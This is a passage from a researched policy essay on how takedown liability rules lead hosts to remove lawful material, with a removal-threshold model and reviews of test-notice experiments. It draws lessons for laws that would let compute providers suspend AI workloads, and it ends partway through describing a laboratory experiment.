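# Over-removal under takedown liability, and what it implies for suspending AI workloads

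## How takedown laws work and what counts as over-removal

Over-removal happens when an online host removes material that the law did not require it to remove. The host may have made a mistake, or it may be acting cautiously because leaving a post up could bring a lawsuit or a fine, while taking it down carries little risk. Researchers have documented the problem mainly in copyright and hate speech, but it now matters for artificial intelligence too, because a law that protects companies when they switch off dangerous AI workloads might lead them to switch off harmless ones as well. The closest available evidence comes from takedown laws, the oldest discussed here dating from 1998, and from cloud companies whose automated systems suspend customers for suspected abuse.

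Suspending AI workloads would fall to compute providers, the firms that rent out the processors and servers on which developers train and run AI systems. A workload is a customer's running job on those machines, such as training a model or answering users' requests (inference). Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers could help to enforce AI rules, up to and including cutting off a customer who breaks them. According to the paper, billing records and basic data on hardware use would probably let a provider tell training from inference and estimate how much computing a job has consumed. But the provider cannot check what data a model is learning from without access to the customer's code and data, whereas a social network can read a post before deciding whether to remove it. Suspending a workload takes the machines away from the job, so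 a training run stops and loses any unsaved progress, while a service that answers requests stops for all its users at once, including those who had no part in whatever prompted the suspension.

In the 1990s, people who objected to online material began to sue the companies that carried it, and it was unclear who was legally responsible. Legislatures responded with takedown laws. *Design Principles for Intermediary Liability Laws* (van Hoboken and Keller, 2019) explains that these laws tried to balance preventing harm against protecting free expression and allowing a new industry to grow. Many rely on notice and takedown, in which someone tells a host that material is unlawful and the host decides whether to remove it, usually without a judge reviewing it first. *Facts and Where to Find Them*, Keller and Leerssen's survey of research on content removal, cites Chile's copyright act as one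 exception, because it requires a host to act only after a court has found the material unlawful.

### The Digital Millennium Copyright Act

The American system covers only copyright. Congress created it in October 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which added section 512 to Title 17 of the U.S. Code. Under section 512(c), a host owes no damages for infringing files that its customers store if it meets certain conditions. It must either be unaware of the infringement and of facts that make it apparent, or act promptly once it learns of them. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also register an agent to receive complaints and remove material "expeditiously" after a proper complaint, though the statute sets no deadline in hours. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers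 Under Section 512(c)* calls this a "grand bargain" in which hosts get shelter from most liability in return for cooperating with copyright owners. Hosts have no duty to monitor what customers upload.

A takedown begins when a copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, sends the host's agent a signed notice. The notice identifies the work and the allegedly infringing copy, gives enough information to find that copy, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The host removes the material and promptly tells the customer. A customer who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, which the host passes on to the complainant. The host then restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant has gone to court by then. So even when every step works as Congress intended, lawful material stays offline for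 at least two weeks after the customer objects.

Complainants and customers face different legal risks. A complainant must swear under penalty of perjury only that they have authority to act for the copyright owner; the claim of infringement itself requires just a good-faith belief. A customer who objects must swear under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, provide a name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Under Section 512(f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" in a notice that material is infringing, or in a counter-notice that it was removed by mistake, owes damages and lawyers' fees to those injured as a result. On its face, the word "knowingly" excludes a complainant who was merely careless or whose search software matched the wrong file.

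Under section 512(i), a host qualifies for any of the section's protections only if it adopts, announces and reasonably implements a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The statute defines neither those circumstances nor how many infringements make a repeat infringer, and its counter-notice procedure doesn't restore closed accounts, only removed material. Account termination is the part of the DMCA most like suspending an AI customer, since the customer loses the whole service rather than one file. A host that terminates too few accounts can forfeit its protection, but section 512 has no comparable penalty for terminating too many. This matters to cloud companies because the statutory definition of a service provider includes any "provider of online services or network access".

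### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany relied on fines under the Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017), known by its German short title, NetzDG. The act applied to commercial social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. It did not cover news sites, private messaging, platforms for specific kinds of content or cloud hosting. It set deadlines for networks to deal with complaints about a list of existing offenses in the Criminal Code, including incitement to hatred, insult and defamation.

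Networks had to remove "manifestly" unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and other unlawful posts generally within seven days. They could take longer than seven days, and let the author respond first, if legality depended on disputed facts, such as whether a damaging statement was true. They could also pass a hard case to a recognized self-regulation body and accept its decision. Networks had to give reasons to both the complainant and the author, and to keep removed posts for ten weeks as evidence. Those that received more than 100 complaints in a year had to publish a report every six months.

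The statute capped fines at €5 million for most violations, but a cross-reference to Germany's general law on regulatory offenses raised the cap tenfold for companies. The Library of Congress (2019) reported that, under the official guidelines on fines, a company could owe up to €50 million for systematically failing to delete unlawful content. A network did not risk a fine that large over one misjudged post, as The Future of Free Speech (2023), a think tank, points out. Before the authorities could fine a network because a post it had left up was unlawful, they needed a court to confirm that the post was unlawful. Facebook was fined because its complaint form was too hard to find, rather than for failing to delete content.

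Even so, the 2017 act set fines for eight offenses, including poor reporting, a defective complaints procedure and a failure to train staff, but not for removing lawful posts. As first enacted, it also gave authors no procedure for getting a post back.

EU rules replaced NetzDG's takedown rules on 17 February 2024. In a press release two weeks earlier, *Kampf gegen Hass und Hetze* (2024), the Bavarian State Government regretted the loss of what it considered an effective tool. The *Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz* (2024), published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), formally repealed NetzDG's sections on complaints and reporting in May. The remaining provisions mainly require some networks to name a person in Germany who can receive legal papers.

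### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, covers anything illegal under EU law or the law of a member state, from hate speech to counterfeit goods. Its central rule, Article 6, resembles section 512(c). A host is not liable for stored material if it does not know the material is illegal, or if it acts expeditiously once it does. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor.

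Under Article 16 of the DSA, anyone may send a host a notice, and the host's form must make it easy to explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location, and confirm a good-faith belief that the complaint is accurate. A notice counts as knowledge only where a diligent host could recognize the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". This eases the pressure to remove material, because a host does not lose its immunity just by receiving a doubtful complaint. Hosts must decide in a timely, diligent and objective way, but the DSA sets no deadline like NetzDG's 24 hours.

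A host that restricts a customer must then provide a statement of reasons under Article 17. The statement sets out the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the law or contract term the host relied on, and the ways to challenge the decision. The duty applies equally to removed posts, suspended services and closed accounts.

Some further duties apply only to online platforms, meaning hosts that also spread their users' material to the public. A platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, must reverse decisions that prove unfounded, and may not leave the review to software alone. Users can also take a dispute to an independent certified body, which normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision does not bind the platform, but the platform pays the fees if the user wins. After a warning, platforms must suspend people who frequently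 post manifestly illegal material and stop processing complaints from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. DMCA section 512 has no equivalent rule for people who repeatedly send unfounded complaints.

Cloud computing counts as hosting under the DSA, but a cloud service is not an online platform merely because it provides the infrastructure for someone else's website or application. Hosting services and online platforms have the following duties.

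| Duty | Cloud host acting as infrastructure | Online platform |
|---|---|---|
| Accept notices of illegal content (Art. 16) | Yes | Yes |
| Give the customer a statement of reasons (Art. 17) | Yes | Yes |
| Report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety (Art. 18) | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a yearly report on moderation (Art. 15) | Yes, unless a small firm | Yes, unless a small firm |
| Run an internal complaints system (Art. 20) | No | Yes, unless a small firm |
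| Take part in out-of-court disputes (Art. 21) | No | Yes, unless a small firm |
| Suspend repeat offenders and abusive complainants (Art. 23) | No | Yes, unless a small firm |
| Send statements of reasons to a public database (Art. 24) | No | Yes, unless a small firm |

A business whose cloud host suspends it in Europe can expect an explanation, but the DSA gives it no right to an internal appeal or out-of-court dispute settlement. It can go to court or use whatever procedure its contract provides. Even the explanation is not quite certain for AI workloads, because Article 17 applies where a host objects to "information provided by the recipient of the service", and that wording fits a stored file better than a training run.

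### Two kinds of safe harbor

Lawyers use "safe harbor" for two protections with different effects. Hosting immunity protects a company from liability for what its users store or post. Under the DMCA and the DSA, the company keeps this immunity only if it removes unlawful material when properly notified. Removal immunity prevents a customer from winning damages for a mistaken removal or account suspension if the company acted in good faith. A host with only hosting immunity still has some reason to hesitate before removing material, because an angry customer may sue, but removal immunity takes that reason away.

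The DMCA contains both hosting immunity, in section 512(c), and removal immunity, in section 512(g). Under removal immunity, a host is not liable "to any person" for taking material down in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. When a host removes a customer's material because of a notice, it keeps this immunity only if it tells the customer and honors the counter-notice procedure. These conditions don't apply when a host acts on its own reading of apparently infringing facts, so it has the same protection without having to offer restoration.

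Another American statute, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, gives hosts more generous protection. It protects them from most claims over their users' speech whether or not they remove anything, with exceptions for intellectual property, sex trafficking and federal crimes. It also protects their decisions to take lawful speech down, as van Hoboken and Keller note.

The DSA gives hosts immunity for storing illegal content, but not for removing content wrongly. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its hosting immunity merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content in good faith. The article gives the host no defense against a customer whose material it wrongly removed, and the European Union expressly left national courts free to order that material restored. NetzDG provided neither kind of immunity and added fines to the liability that networks already faced.

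A law shielding companies that halt dangerous AI workloads would grant removal immunity, so the DMCA's restoration procedure is a closer precedent than the better-known rules on hosting. Most research on takedown, however, concerns hosts that feared liability for leaving material up. Its findings apply most directly to compute providers that face similar liability for letting a workload run.

### Why over-removal is hard to count

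Keller and Leerssen call over-removal "a constant byproduct" of notice-and-takedown systems. Their examples include videos documenting police brutality in Ecuador, American news coverage of fraud investigations, criticism of religious organizations, and scientific reporting. The opposite error, under-removal, is a host's failure to remove material that the law required it to remove. A large host can easily make both errors. Keller and Leerssen's examples show that over-removal happens, but it is much harder to establish how often.

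Over-removal is hard to measure partly because outsiders can seldom see what a deleted post contained. NetzDG required platforms to store removed posts for ten weeks as evidence, but it did not open them to the public. The DSA's public database contains platforms' reasons for their decisions but not the posts themselves. Researchers can therefore see that a platform removed a post as hate speech, but they cannot judge from the database whether it was.

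Even when the material survives, people disagree about the law. Whether a film clip infringes copyright can depend on its length and purpose. Whether an accusation is defamatory can depend on whether it is true, and a researcher may be no more able to find that out than the host was. Keller and Leerssen acknowledge that any published error rate depends on such judgments, and critics have disputed even the study that Keller and Leerssen consider the most thorough.

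Company rules make over-removal harder to measure. Platforms ban a great deal of lawful material, such as spam, pornography or photographs that do not belong on a property site, and they are normally within their rights to remove it. American courts have consistently upheld such removals, though in 2018 lower courts in Germany and Brazil sided with users. If over-removal means removing anything lawful, the count includes every deleted spam message and many other deletions that nobody regrets. Counting only removals that break the company's own rules would leave out a lawful political post deleted under a broadly worded ban. Keller and Leerssen observe that a platform can simplify its legal work, and avoid trouble with governments, by prohibiting more than the law does. Some removals that began with legal pressure will then appear in the statistics as routine enforcement of company rules.

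Researchers who agree on what counts as a wrongful removal can still report very different rates. Suppose a host receives 1,000 notices, 900 correct and 100 about lawful material, and removes everything reported without checking. One researcher divides the wrongful removals by all removals and gets 10 percent. Another divides them by the number of lawful items that drew a notice and gets 100 percent. If the service carries a million lawful posts, a third can report that it wrongly removed 0.01 percent of them. The 10 percent figure depends mostly on how many bad notices people sent, while the 100 percent figure measures whether the host can tell bad notices from good ones.

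## Why liability pushes hosts to remove too much

American courts worried about over-removal long before the internet. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for stocking an obscene book even if they did not know what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers would sell only books they had inspected, and that fear of prosecution would lead them to drop some lawful books too. The public would then lose access to books the government could not have banned directly.

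### Collateral censorship

Legal scholars call this effect collateral censorship. It occurs when a private intermediary, such as a bookseller or a host, suppresses other people's speech to avoid liability for it. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, takes the concept from articles by Michael Meyerson (1995) and Jack Balkin (1999). Kreimer (2006) calls the same idea "proxy censorship."

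Any law against harmful speech discourages some lawful speech. For example, a blogger who fears a defamation suit may hold back a true story. If that were the only problem, the remedy would be to change defamation law for everyone. Wu argues that collateral censorship does further harm because an intermediary will suppress material that its author would have published under the same law.

People post reviews and comments to build a reputation, warn others, get back at a company that cheated them, or express themselves. A host gets none of these benefits. It may earn advertising revenue, but that depends on the total volume of posts and hardly changes when one is removed. Authors also usually have better evidence than hosts. A customer who accuses a builder of fraud was there when the work went wrong, while the host has to judge the accusation from a distance, quickly, and alongside many others.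 Wu points out that on a financial message board, a true report of corporate wrongdoing may be the most valuable post and also the riskiest to host.

In principle, an author could remove the host's fear by promising to pay its legal costs. Wu doubts that this would work often, because bargaining over individual posts is impractical and a promise to pay is worth little if the author has no money. Some supporters of liability argue that hosts that delete too much will lose customers. Wu accepts that competition may reduce over-removal but does not expect it to solve the problem, partly because users often have little real choice of host.

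Early internet cases showed that a host's incentive to moderate depends on the exact liability rule. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated an online service like a bookstore, liable for defamatory material only if it knew or had reason to know about it. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court treated a rival service like a newspaper, liable for everything on its bulletin boards, partly because Prodigy screened posts with software and enforced guidelines. A host could therefore increase its liability by trying to remove harmful material, which gave it a reason not to try. Congress passed section 230 partly to reverse that decision.

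A federal appeals court then held, in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), that section 230 protects a host from liability for a defamatory post even after someone has complained about it. The court reasoned that liability after a complaint would give hosts a "natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", so anyone who disliked a post could get it removed by calling it defamatory. But section 230 does not cover copyright, and the DMCA's notice and takedown system creates the same incentive.

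Keller explains in *Internet Platforms* that a host's cheapest response to a complaint is to believe it, which avoids both the legal risk and the wages of someone to check whether the claim is valid. A copyright owner or a politician can choose to tolerate a joke at their expense, but a host that has received a complaint about the joke cannot safely make that choice for them.

Wu's article is largely about the theory's limits. A host that is really the speaker, such as a blogger who repeats a rumor, has a speaker's incentives and should face a speaker's liability. The theory also doesn't justify immunity from duties that lawmakers designed for intermediaries. Wu's examples include record-keeping rules and an internet provider's promise to scan its customers' email for viruses. A law requiring compute providers to keep records of their customers would be such a duty. It might still lead cautious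 providers to turn some customers away, but critics would have to argue that the duty was badly designed.

### The removal threshold

A short calculation shows how strong the incentive to remove can be. Suppose that a host is looking at an item and thinks there is a probability p that it violates the law. If the host leaves up a violation, it pays a cost L, which includes damages, fines and lawyers' fees. If it removes something lawful, it pays a cost C, which includes any claim by the customer and the loss of that customer's goodwill. On average, leaving the item up costs p × L and removing it costs (1 − p) × C. A host that considers only its own costs removes the item when

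p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently, when p > C / (C + L).

The fraction on the right is the removal threshold. If C is 20 and L is 80, to use illustrative numbers, the threshold is 20 / 100, or 20 percent, so the host will remove an item that is almost four times as likely to be lawful as unlawful. Suppose a new law then grants removal immunity. Customers can no longer sue, and C falls to 1, which reflects only a little lost goodwill. The threshold drops to 1 / 81, or about 1.2 percent, and the host will remove items even when the odds are nearly 80 to 1 that they are lawful.

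The same reasoning gives a threshold for society, based on different losses from the host's. Removal does more good than harm when p is above V / (V + H), where V is the value lost when a host removes something lawful, including the loss to readers and other customers, and H is the harm done by a violation that stays up. If V is 60 and H is 140, the threshold is 30 percent. The host in the first example therefore takes down items with p between 20 and 30 percent that society would be better off keeping. Removal immunity widens that range to between 1.2 and 30 percent.

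Some over-removal would remain even if the host used society's threshold. If the host removed every item with a 40 percent chance of being unlawful, 60 percent of those items would be lawful. The formula identifies the additional over-removal that occurs because the host's costs differ from society's.

The threshold depends on the ratio of C, the cost of removing something lawful, to L, the fine for leaving a violation up. Either halving C or doubling L lowers the threshold from 20 to about 11 percent. Removal immunity and heavier fines therefore both lower the threshold, and a law that combines them lowers it more than either would alone.

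How much lawful material disappears depends on what people complain about as well as on the threshold. If nearly every complaint concerns an obvious pirate copy, with a 95 percent or higher probability of infringement, lowering the threshold from 20 to 1.2 percent changes very little, which is one reason to be cautious about the theory. Erickson and Kretschmer (2019), in *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability*, reviewed two decades of research on notice and takedown and concluded that the potential for abuse was real but probably overstated. They found that enforcement costs encouraged copyright owners to pursue straightforward piracy and largely tolerate users who reworked their material.

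Hosts can also investigate before deciding. Grimmelmann (2023), in *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability*, describes a formal model he developed with the economist Pengfei Zhang in which a platform sees only the probability that each item is harmful. The platform can take the item down, leave it up, or pay to find out for certain.

Removal immunity makes the host less careful as well as quicker to remove. Suppose that a reliable check costs 10 in the example above. With C at 20 and L at 80, checking is the cheapest choice whenever the probability is between 12.5 and 50 percent, and it would save all the lawful items in that range. Below that range the host leaves the item up, and above it the host removes the item without checking. But once immunity has cut C to 1, removing an item without checking never costs the host more than 1, so the host will never pay 10 for a check. Real checks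 are less reliable than those in the model, since a lawyer who studies a post for an hour may still be unsure how a court would rule.

### When hosts remove too little

The same formula can predict under-removal. Many violations never lead to a lawsuit or a fine, which reduces the average cost of leaving them up. If only one violation in four has any consequences for the host, L falls from 80 to 20 and the threshold rises to 50 percent. The host then leaves up items that society would want removed.

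Revenue can have a similar effect. Suppose an item earns the host R while it stays up, whether or not it is lawful. Removing it then costs the host R, plus C if the item is lawful, so the threshold becomes (C + R) / (C + L). The following table applies this formula to the same illustrative numbers, for which society's threshold is 30 percent.

| Situation | C | L | R | Host's threshold | Result |
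|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20% | Removes too much |
| Removal immunity | 1 | 80 | 0 | 1.2% | Removes far too much |
| Weak enforcement | 20 | 20 | 0 | 50% | Removes too little |
| Revenue at stake | 20 | 80 | 20 | 40% | Removes too little |
| Revenue at stake, with removal immunity | 1 | 80 | 20 | 26% | Removes slightly too much |

A social network earns almost nothing from a single post, but Wu notes that an auction site loses money on each listing it blocks. Compute providers are like the auction site because a suspended customer stops paying. This gives them a reason to hesitate before suspending a customer, even one who cannot sue, although the reason is much weaker for a small account than for a large one.

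*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform that profits from connecting firms with users, where some of the firms are harmful. If those firms can pay for all the harm they cause, the threat of being sued deters them, and the platform does not need to be liable. If they cannot, making the platform liable for the harm they leave unpaid gives it more reason to raise its prices and to find and block harmful firms. But in an earlier draft, Hua and Spier (2023) warned that a platform may overinvest in detection and removal if it has to pay for all of that remaining harm, so partial liability can work better.

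In the example above, partial liability that reduced L from 80 to about 47 would raise the host's threshold from 20 to 30 percent, the same as society's. A legislature could get the same result by raising C to about 34 instead, for instance by charging hosts for wrongful removals. The DSA does something like this when it makes platforms pay the fees for out-of-court disputes that users win, and Fiala and Husovec have tested a similar charge in a laboratory experiment.

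Other economists think the greater danger is too little liability. *Safe Harbors and the Evolution of Online Platform Markets* (Beard, Ford and Stern, 2018) presents a model in which minimal liability for copyright infringement favors platforms that carry pirated material over more responsible ones. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that the usual economic case for broad immunity is out of date because it overlooks how much platforms can earn from bad actors and how far automated monitoring can now prevent harm. Automation makes checking cheaper, which should reduce both wrongful removals and missed violations, but only where software can tell a violation from a lawful use.

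Hosts also remove material for reasons unrelated to liability. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) begins its survey with the incentives platforms have to stop misconduct when the law doesn't hold them responsible for it. One such incentive is keeping advertisers. Keller recalls that YouTube changed its policies almost overnight in 2017 after advertisers threatened to leave over hateful and extremist videos. When removing offensive but lawful material pleases advertisers, C is negative, and the host will remove the material no matter how unlikely it is to be illegal.

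Even a platform that faces no liability may remove the wrong posts. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, model a platform that moderates to attract users. Because its technology is imperfect, the platform may do best by deleting more moderate posts than extreme ones. They also find that advertising-funded platforms do not necessarily benefit from better moderation technology, whereas subscription-funded ones do. A high rate of mistaken deletions therefore does not prove that liability caused them.

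### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law that President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, combines a short deadline, a large fine and immunity for removing material. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. As the National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) explains, the law also requires platforms to maintain a process for removing such images on request, and gave them a year to set one up. This requirement applies to websites and apps that mainly carry material from their users, but not to internet access providers or email services.

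Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove a nonconsensual intimate image after receiving a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them. They must also remove known identical copies, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces these duties. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, puts the civil penalty for platforms at $53,088 per violation.

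The act also protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published on the day the removal duties took effect, points out that the act gives users no right to appeal or to have material restored, and sets no penalty for bad-faith requests. Under the DMCA, by contrast, a host that removes material after a notice is immune from liability for the removal only if it honors counter-notices.

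Under these rules, the threshold for removal can be extremely low. Suppose that wrongly removing an image costs a platform $50 in lost goodwill, and that leaving up an image it should have removed always brings the full $53,088 penalty. The platform should then remove any image with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being a violation. This result depends heavily on enforcement. If the FTC penalized only one failure in a thousand, the average penalty per failure would be about $53, and the threshold would rise to just under 50 percent. The $50 and the enforcement rates are invented, but they show why the size of the penalty alone doesn't predict what platforms will do. Investigation would also be difficult, because a moderator usually can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to its publication, and has only two days to find out.

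Techdirt's article acknowledges that the act could do a lot of good, since victims often fear that employers or partners will search for their names and find the images. But it warns that people will use the same process against lawful material, such as consensual adult images and posts by gay and transgender people, and notes that President Trump vowed to use the act against unflattering speech about himself. The duty to remove copies would increase the effect of a false request, because one mistaken decision can remove the same image everywhere on the platform.

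Early enforcement has focused on platforms that remove too little. The FTC opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report platforms that fail to remove an image or have no process for requesting removal. Its guidance to companies, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), recommends numbering each request so that victims can track it, and warns platforms to be ready to prove compliance. In September, the FTC followed with a notice for consumers, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

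In June, the Justice Department also announced a criminal case involving websites that allegedly published AI-generated intimate images, and seized their domain names. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, welcomed the first domain seizures under the act in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026). But as ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) notes, the case arose under the act's criminal provisions, so it provides little evidence of how ordinary platforms handle removal requests.

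Some signs suggest that victims still have trouble using the process. When the duties took effect, Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reported that Instagram's app mentioned its detailed form only in a small note at the bottom of a screen, which linked to a page outside the app. Meta, which owns Instagram, told Indicator that it supported the law and had already complied for several months. A form that is hard to find reduces both genuine and false requests, whatever threshold the platform applies to those it receives.

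No platform appears to have published how many images it has removed under the act, how many requests it rejected, or how many images it later restored, and the act does not require it to. Techdirt's article urged platforms to include these figures in their regular transparency reports by the end of 2026, along with their policies on appeals and on accounts that attract repeated requests. The FTC's complaint site cannot supply these figures, because it collects reports of images that stayed up but not of lawful images that were removed.

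## Experiments with test notices and simulated platforms

Researchers can avoid most arguments about whether a removal was wrongful by choosing the material themselves. Some post something plainly lawful, send the host a false complaint, and record what happens. Others have reported unlawful material to see whether it stays up. An economist and a lawyer have also simulated a platform in a laboratory, fixing the right answer to every case in advance.

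### False complaints about lawful material

In 2003, Oxford researchers Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is out of copyright, on two websites, one with a major British provider and the other with an established American one. They then complained to both companies on behalf of a nonexistent John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. Ahlert (2004) recounts in *How Liberty was lost on the internet* that the British provider removed the page almost immediately, while the American one replied with detailed questions.

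The researchers attributed the difference to the law. According to Copyright Evidence's database entry on the study, *Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (N.D.)*, the American provider insisted on the formal statements the DMCA requires, whereas Europe had no standard procedure. But a test of one company in each country cannot separate the effect of the law from the two companies' own practices.

The American half of the test also stopped early. In a mailing-list message, *more on copyright takedown experiment*, Ahlert (2004) wrote that the team gave up after two exchanges because continuing would have meant lying under penalty of perjury. He believed that the provider was following a script without looking at the page. A complainant willing to lie might have succeeded.

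Nas (2004), in *The Multatuli Project*, describes a larger test that she ran for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. She set up websites with ten Dutch providers and posted an 1871 text by Multatuli, one of the country's most famous authors. The first line gave the date, and a line at the end stated that the work was in the public domain. An invented lawyer for an invented "E.D. Dekkers society" then emailed the providers from a Hotmail address to claim the copyright. Seven of the ten providers took the text down.

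One hosting company removed the text within three hours, telling the complainant that it normally required written proof but had made an exception. Another sent him its customer's address, telephone number and date of birth, which he had not requested. Two internet access providers made him complete a questionnaire, then accepted his answers even though they contained no new argument and gave the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall. All three specialist hosting companies, the firms in the sample most like today's cloud providers, removed the text.

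Only one provider, XS4ALL, showed any sign of having read the page. Its lawyer replied that the author had died in 1887 and that the copyright had expired. UPC refused to act because it could not verify that a Hotmail user represented the society. Freeler sent only automatic replies, so it counts as one of the three providers that kept the lawful text online, but it might have ignored a valid complaint too.

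Nas had worked for XS4ALL until 2002 and still advised it, though she states that it received no special treatment. More seriously, the imaginary customer never answered the providers' messages. Several providers allowed the customer a day or two to respond, and a real author could have pointed out the date. Nas kept the customer silent to see what providers would do when they had to decide alone, so her result describes uncontested complaints. The sample is also small. Even if she had picked the ten providers at random, seven removals would be consistent with a true removal rate from about 35 to 93 percent.

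The share of removals that are wrongful also depends on the share of notices that are bad, so the result does not mean that seven in ten removals were wrongful. If hosts act on every valid notice and on 70 percent of bad ones, about 1.4 percent of removals will be wrongful when 2 percent of notices are bad, and about 23 percent when 30 percent are. Researchers can estimate the share of bad notices only by examining real notices.

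A test in India used more ambiguous material and deliberately defective notices. Rules issued there in April 2011 gave hosts and search engines 36 hours to act on complaints about many kinds of prohibited material, including anything "disparaging", which the rules did not define. For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent notices to seven prominent companies, whose names he withheld. Some notices did not explain how the material affected him, and some targeted whole websites without identifying an unlawful page. By his count, six of the seven companies over-complied.

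Two news sites removed more than Dara had asked them to. He complained to one site about a reader's comment on the campaign for a separate state of Telangana, and the site deleted all 15 comments under the article. The other deleted a comment welcoming the legalization of sports betting, along with seven that followed it. But when he complained about a news article that the second company had published itself, the company defended the article as a contribution to public debate and kept it up. This fits the theory that hosts defend their own speech more readily than their users', although the takedown rules did not cover the company's own articles.

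Dara also asked a search engine to remove links to three websites connected with gambling. Its representative replied after five days that the rules did not apply to search engines, but the company removed all three sites from its results. The removals covered sections devoted to games of skill such as chess, and one entire site that only published papers on the mathematics of gambling. Dara contacted the owners of all three sites, and the only one who replied had heard nothing from the search engine before or after the removal.

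The right answers were less certain here than in the Dutch test, because two of the three websites did offer online gambling and a literal reading of the rules would ban anything "relating to" gambling. The clearest overreaction was the deletion of 21 comments that nobody had complained about. Dara warns that one company in his sample may have obtained its search results from another, so the seven responses to his notices may not all be independent. He did the work on a Google Policy Fellowship, and Google has an interest in lighter liability.

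### Accurate complaints about unlawful material

In an overview for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Keller writes that many studies of over-removal come from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression, and she hopes for more data from people harmed by material that stays up. The Counter Extremism Project's *NetzDG 2.0* (2020) comes from an advocacy group concerned about that harm. Over two weeks in early 2020, the group searched YouTube, Facebook and Instagram for material from organizations banned in Germany, where displaying their logos is generally illegal. It reported 92 items through the platforms' NetzDG forms, citing the relevant ban each time. The platforms blocked or removed 40 of them (43.5 percent).

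All 52 failures were on YouTube, which removed only 28 of the 80 items reported to it, or 35 percent. It blocked some videos while leaving nearly identical ones online. Facebook blocked both reported photos within hours, but left up about 400 similar, unreported photos in the same profile. Instagram removed all ten reported profiles.

The group chose the items and judged their legality itself, and it describes no outside check on its choices. German law allows banned logos in education, art and journalism, though the group says it excluded news reports and commentary. YouTube had blocked all the reported videos by late April, which supports the group's judgment, but an official order or notice seems to have prompted many of those later blocks. The group also wanted platforms to use automated upload filters and had helped to present one in 2015, so a low removal rate strengthened its case.

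The result also depended heavily on what the group reported. In an earlier German government investigation in 2016 and 2017, testers reported 200 items to each company. YouTube removed 90 percent, Facebook 39 percent and Twitter 1 percent. The two tests used different material, so neither figure gives YouTube's general rate of under-removal.

A host that obeyed every complaint would score perfectly in the Counter Extremism Project's test but fail Nas's, because the first used only valid complaints and the second only invalid ones. To measure whether a host can tell the two apart, researchers would need to send it both kinds. Regulators have sometimes overlooked this distinction. In a 2019 post on the law blog Balkinization, Husovec objected that the European Commission treated rising removal rates under its hate speech agreement with technology companies as progress, without checking whether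 the complaints were correct.

A more recent test, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), compared two ways of reporting images to X. The researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images, then reported half as copyright infringement under the DMCA and half under X's own policy against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others within three weeks, according to *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, a summary from the University of Michigan School of Information.

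X could lose its hosting immunity by ignoring a valid copyright notice, while ignoring a report under its own policy carried much less legal risk before the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The contrast fits the theory that liability drives removal, although X may also have sent the two kinds of report to different teams. Copyright notices don't always work so quickly. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied copyright reports about intimate images across many web hosts and found that only 4 percent of the reported addresses came down within 48 hours. The sites reported most often for noncommercial images were small, so X's response may not be typical.

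### A simulated platform

In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) tested whether making hosts pay for wrongful removals would reduce them. They paired 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands as "providers" and "content creators", who swapped roles every five rounds. The instructions called them players A and B and never mentioned online platforms.

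In each round, the provider had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. A maze with a solution represented unlawful material, and half the mazes had one. Answering "yes" represented taking the material down, and "no" represented keeping it up. The creator had 30 seconds to study the same maze, because authors usually know their own work better than a host does.

Both players began each round with 10 tokens. A takedown, correct or not, cost the creator 4 tokens and the provider nothing. If the provider wrongly kept material up, its risk of losing all its earnings from that set of five rounds rose by 10 percentage points. With about 50 tokens at stake, each such mistake cost the provider roughly 5 tokens on average. Since wrongful takedowns were free for the provider, its removal threshold was effectively zero.

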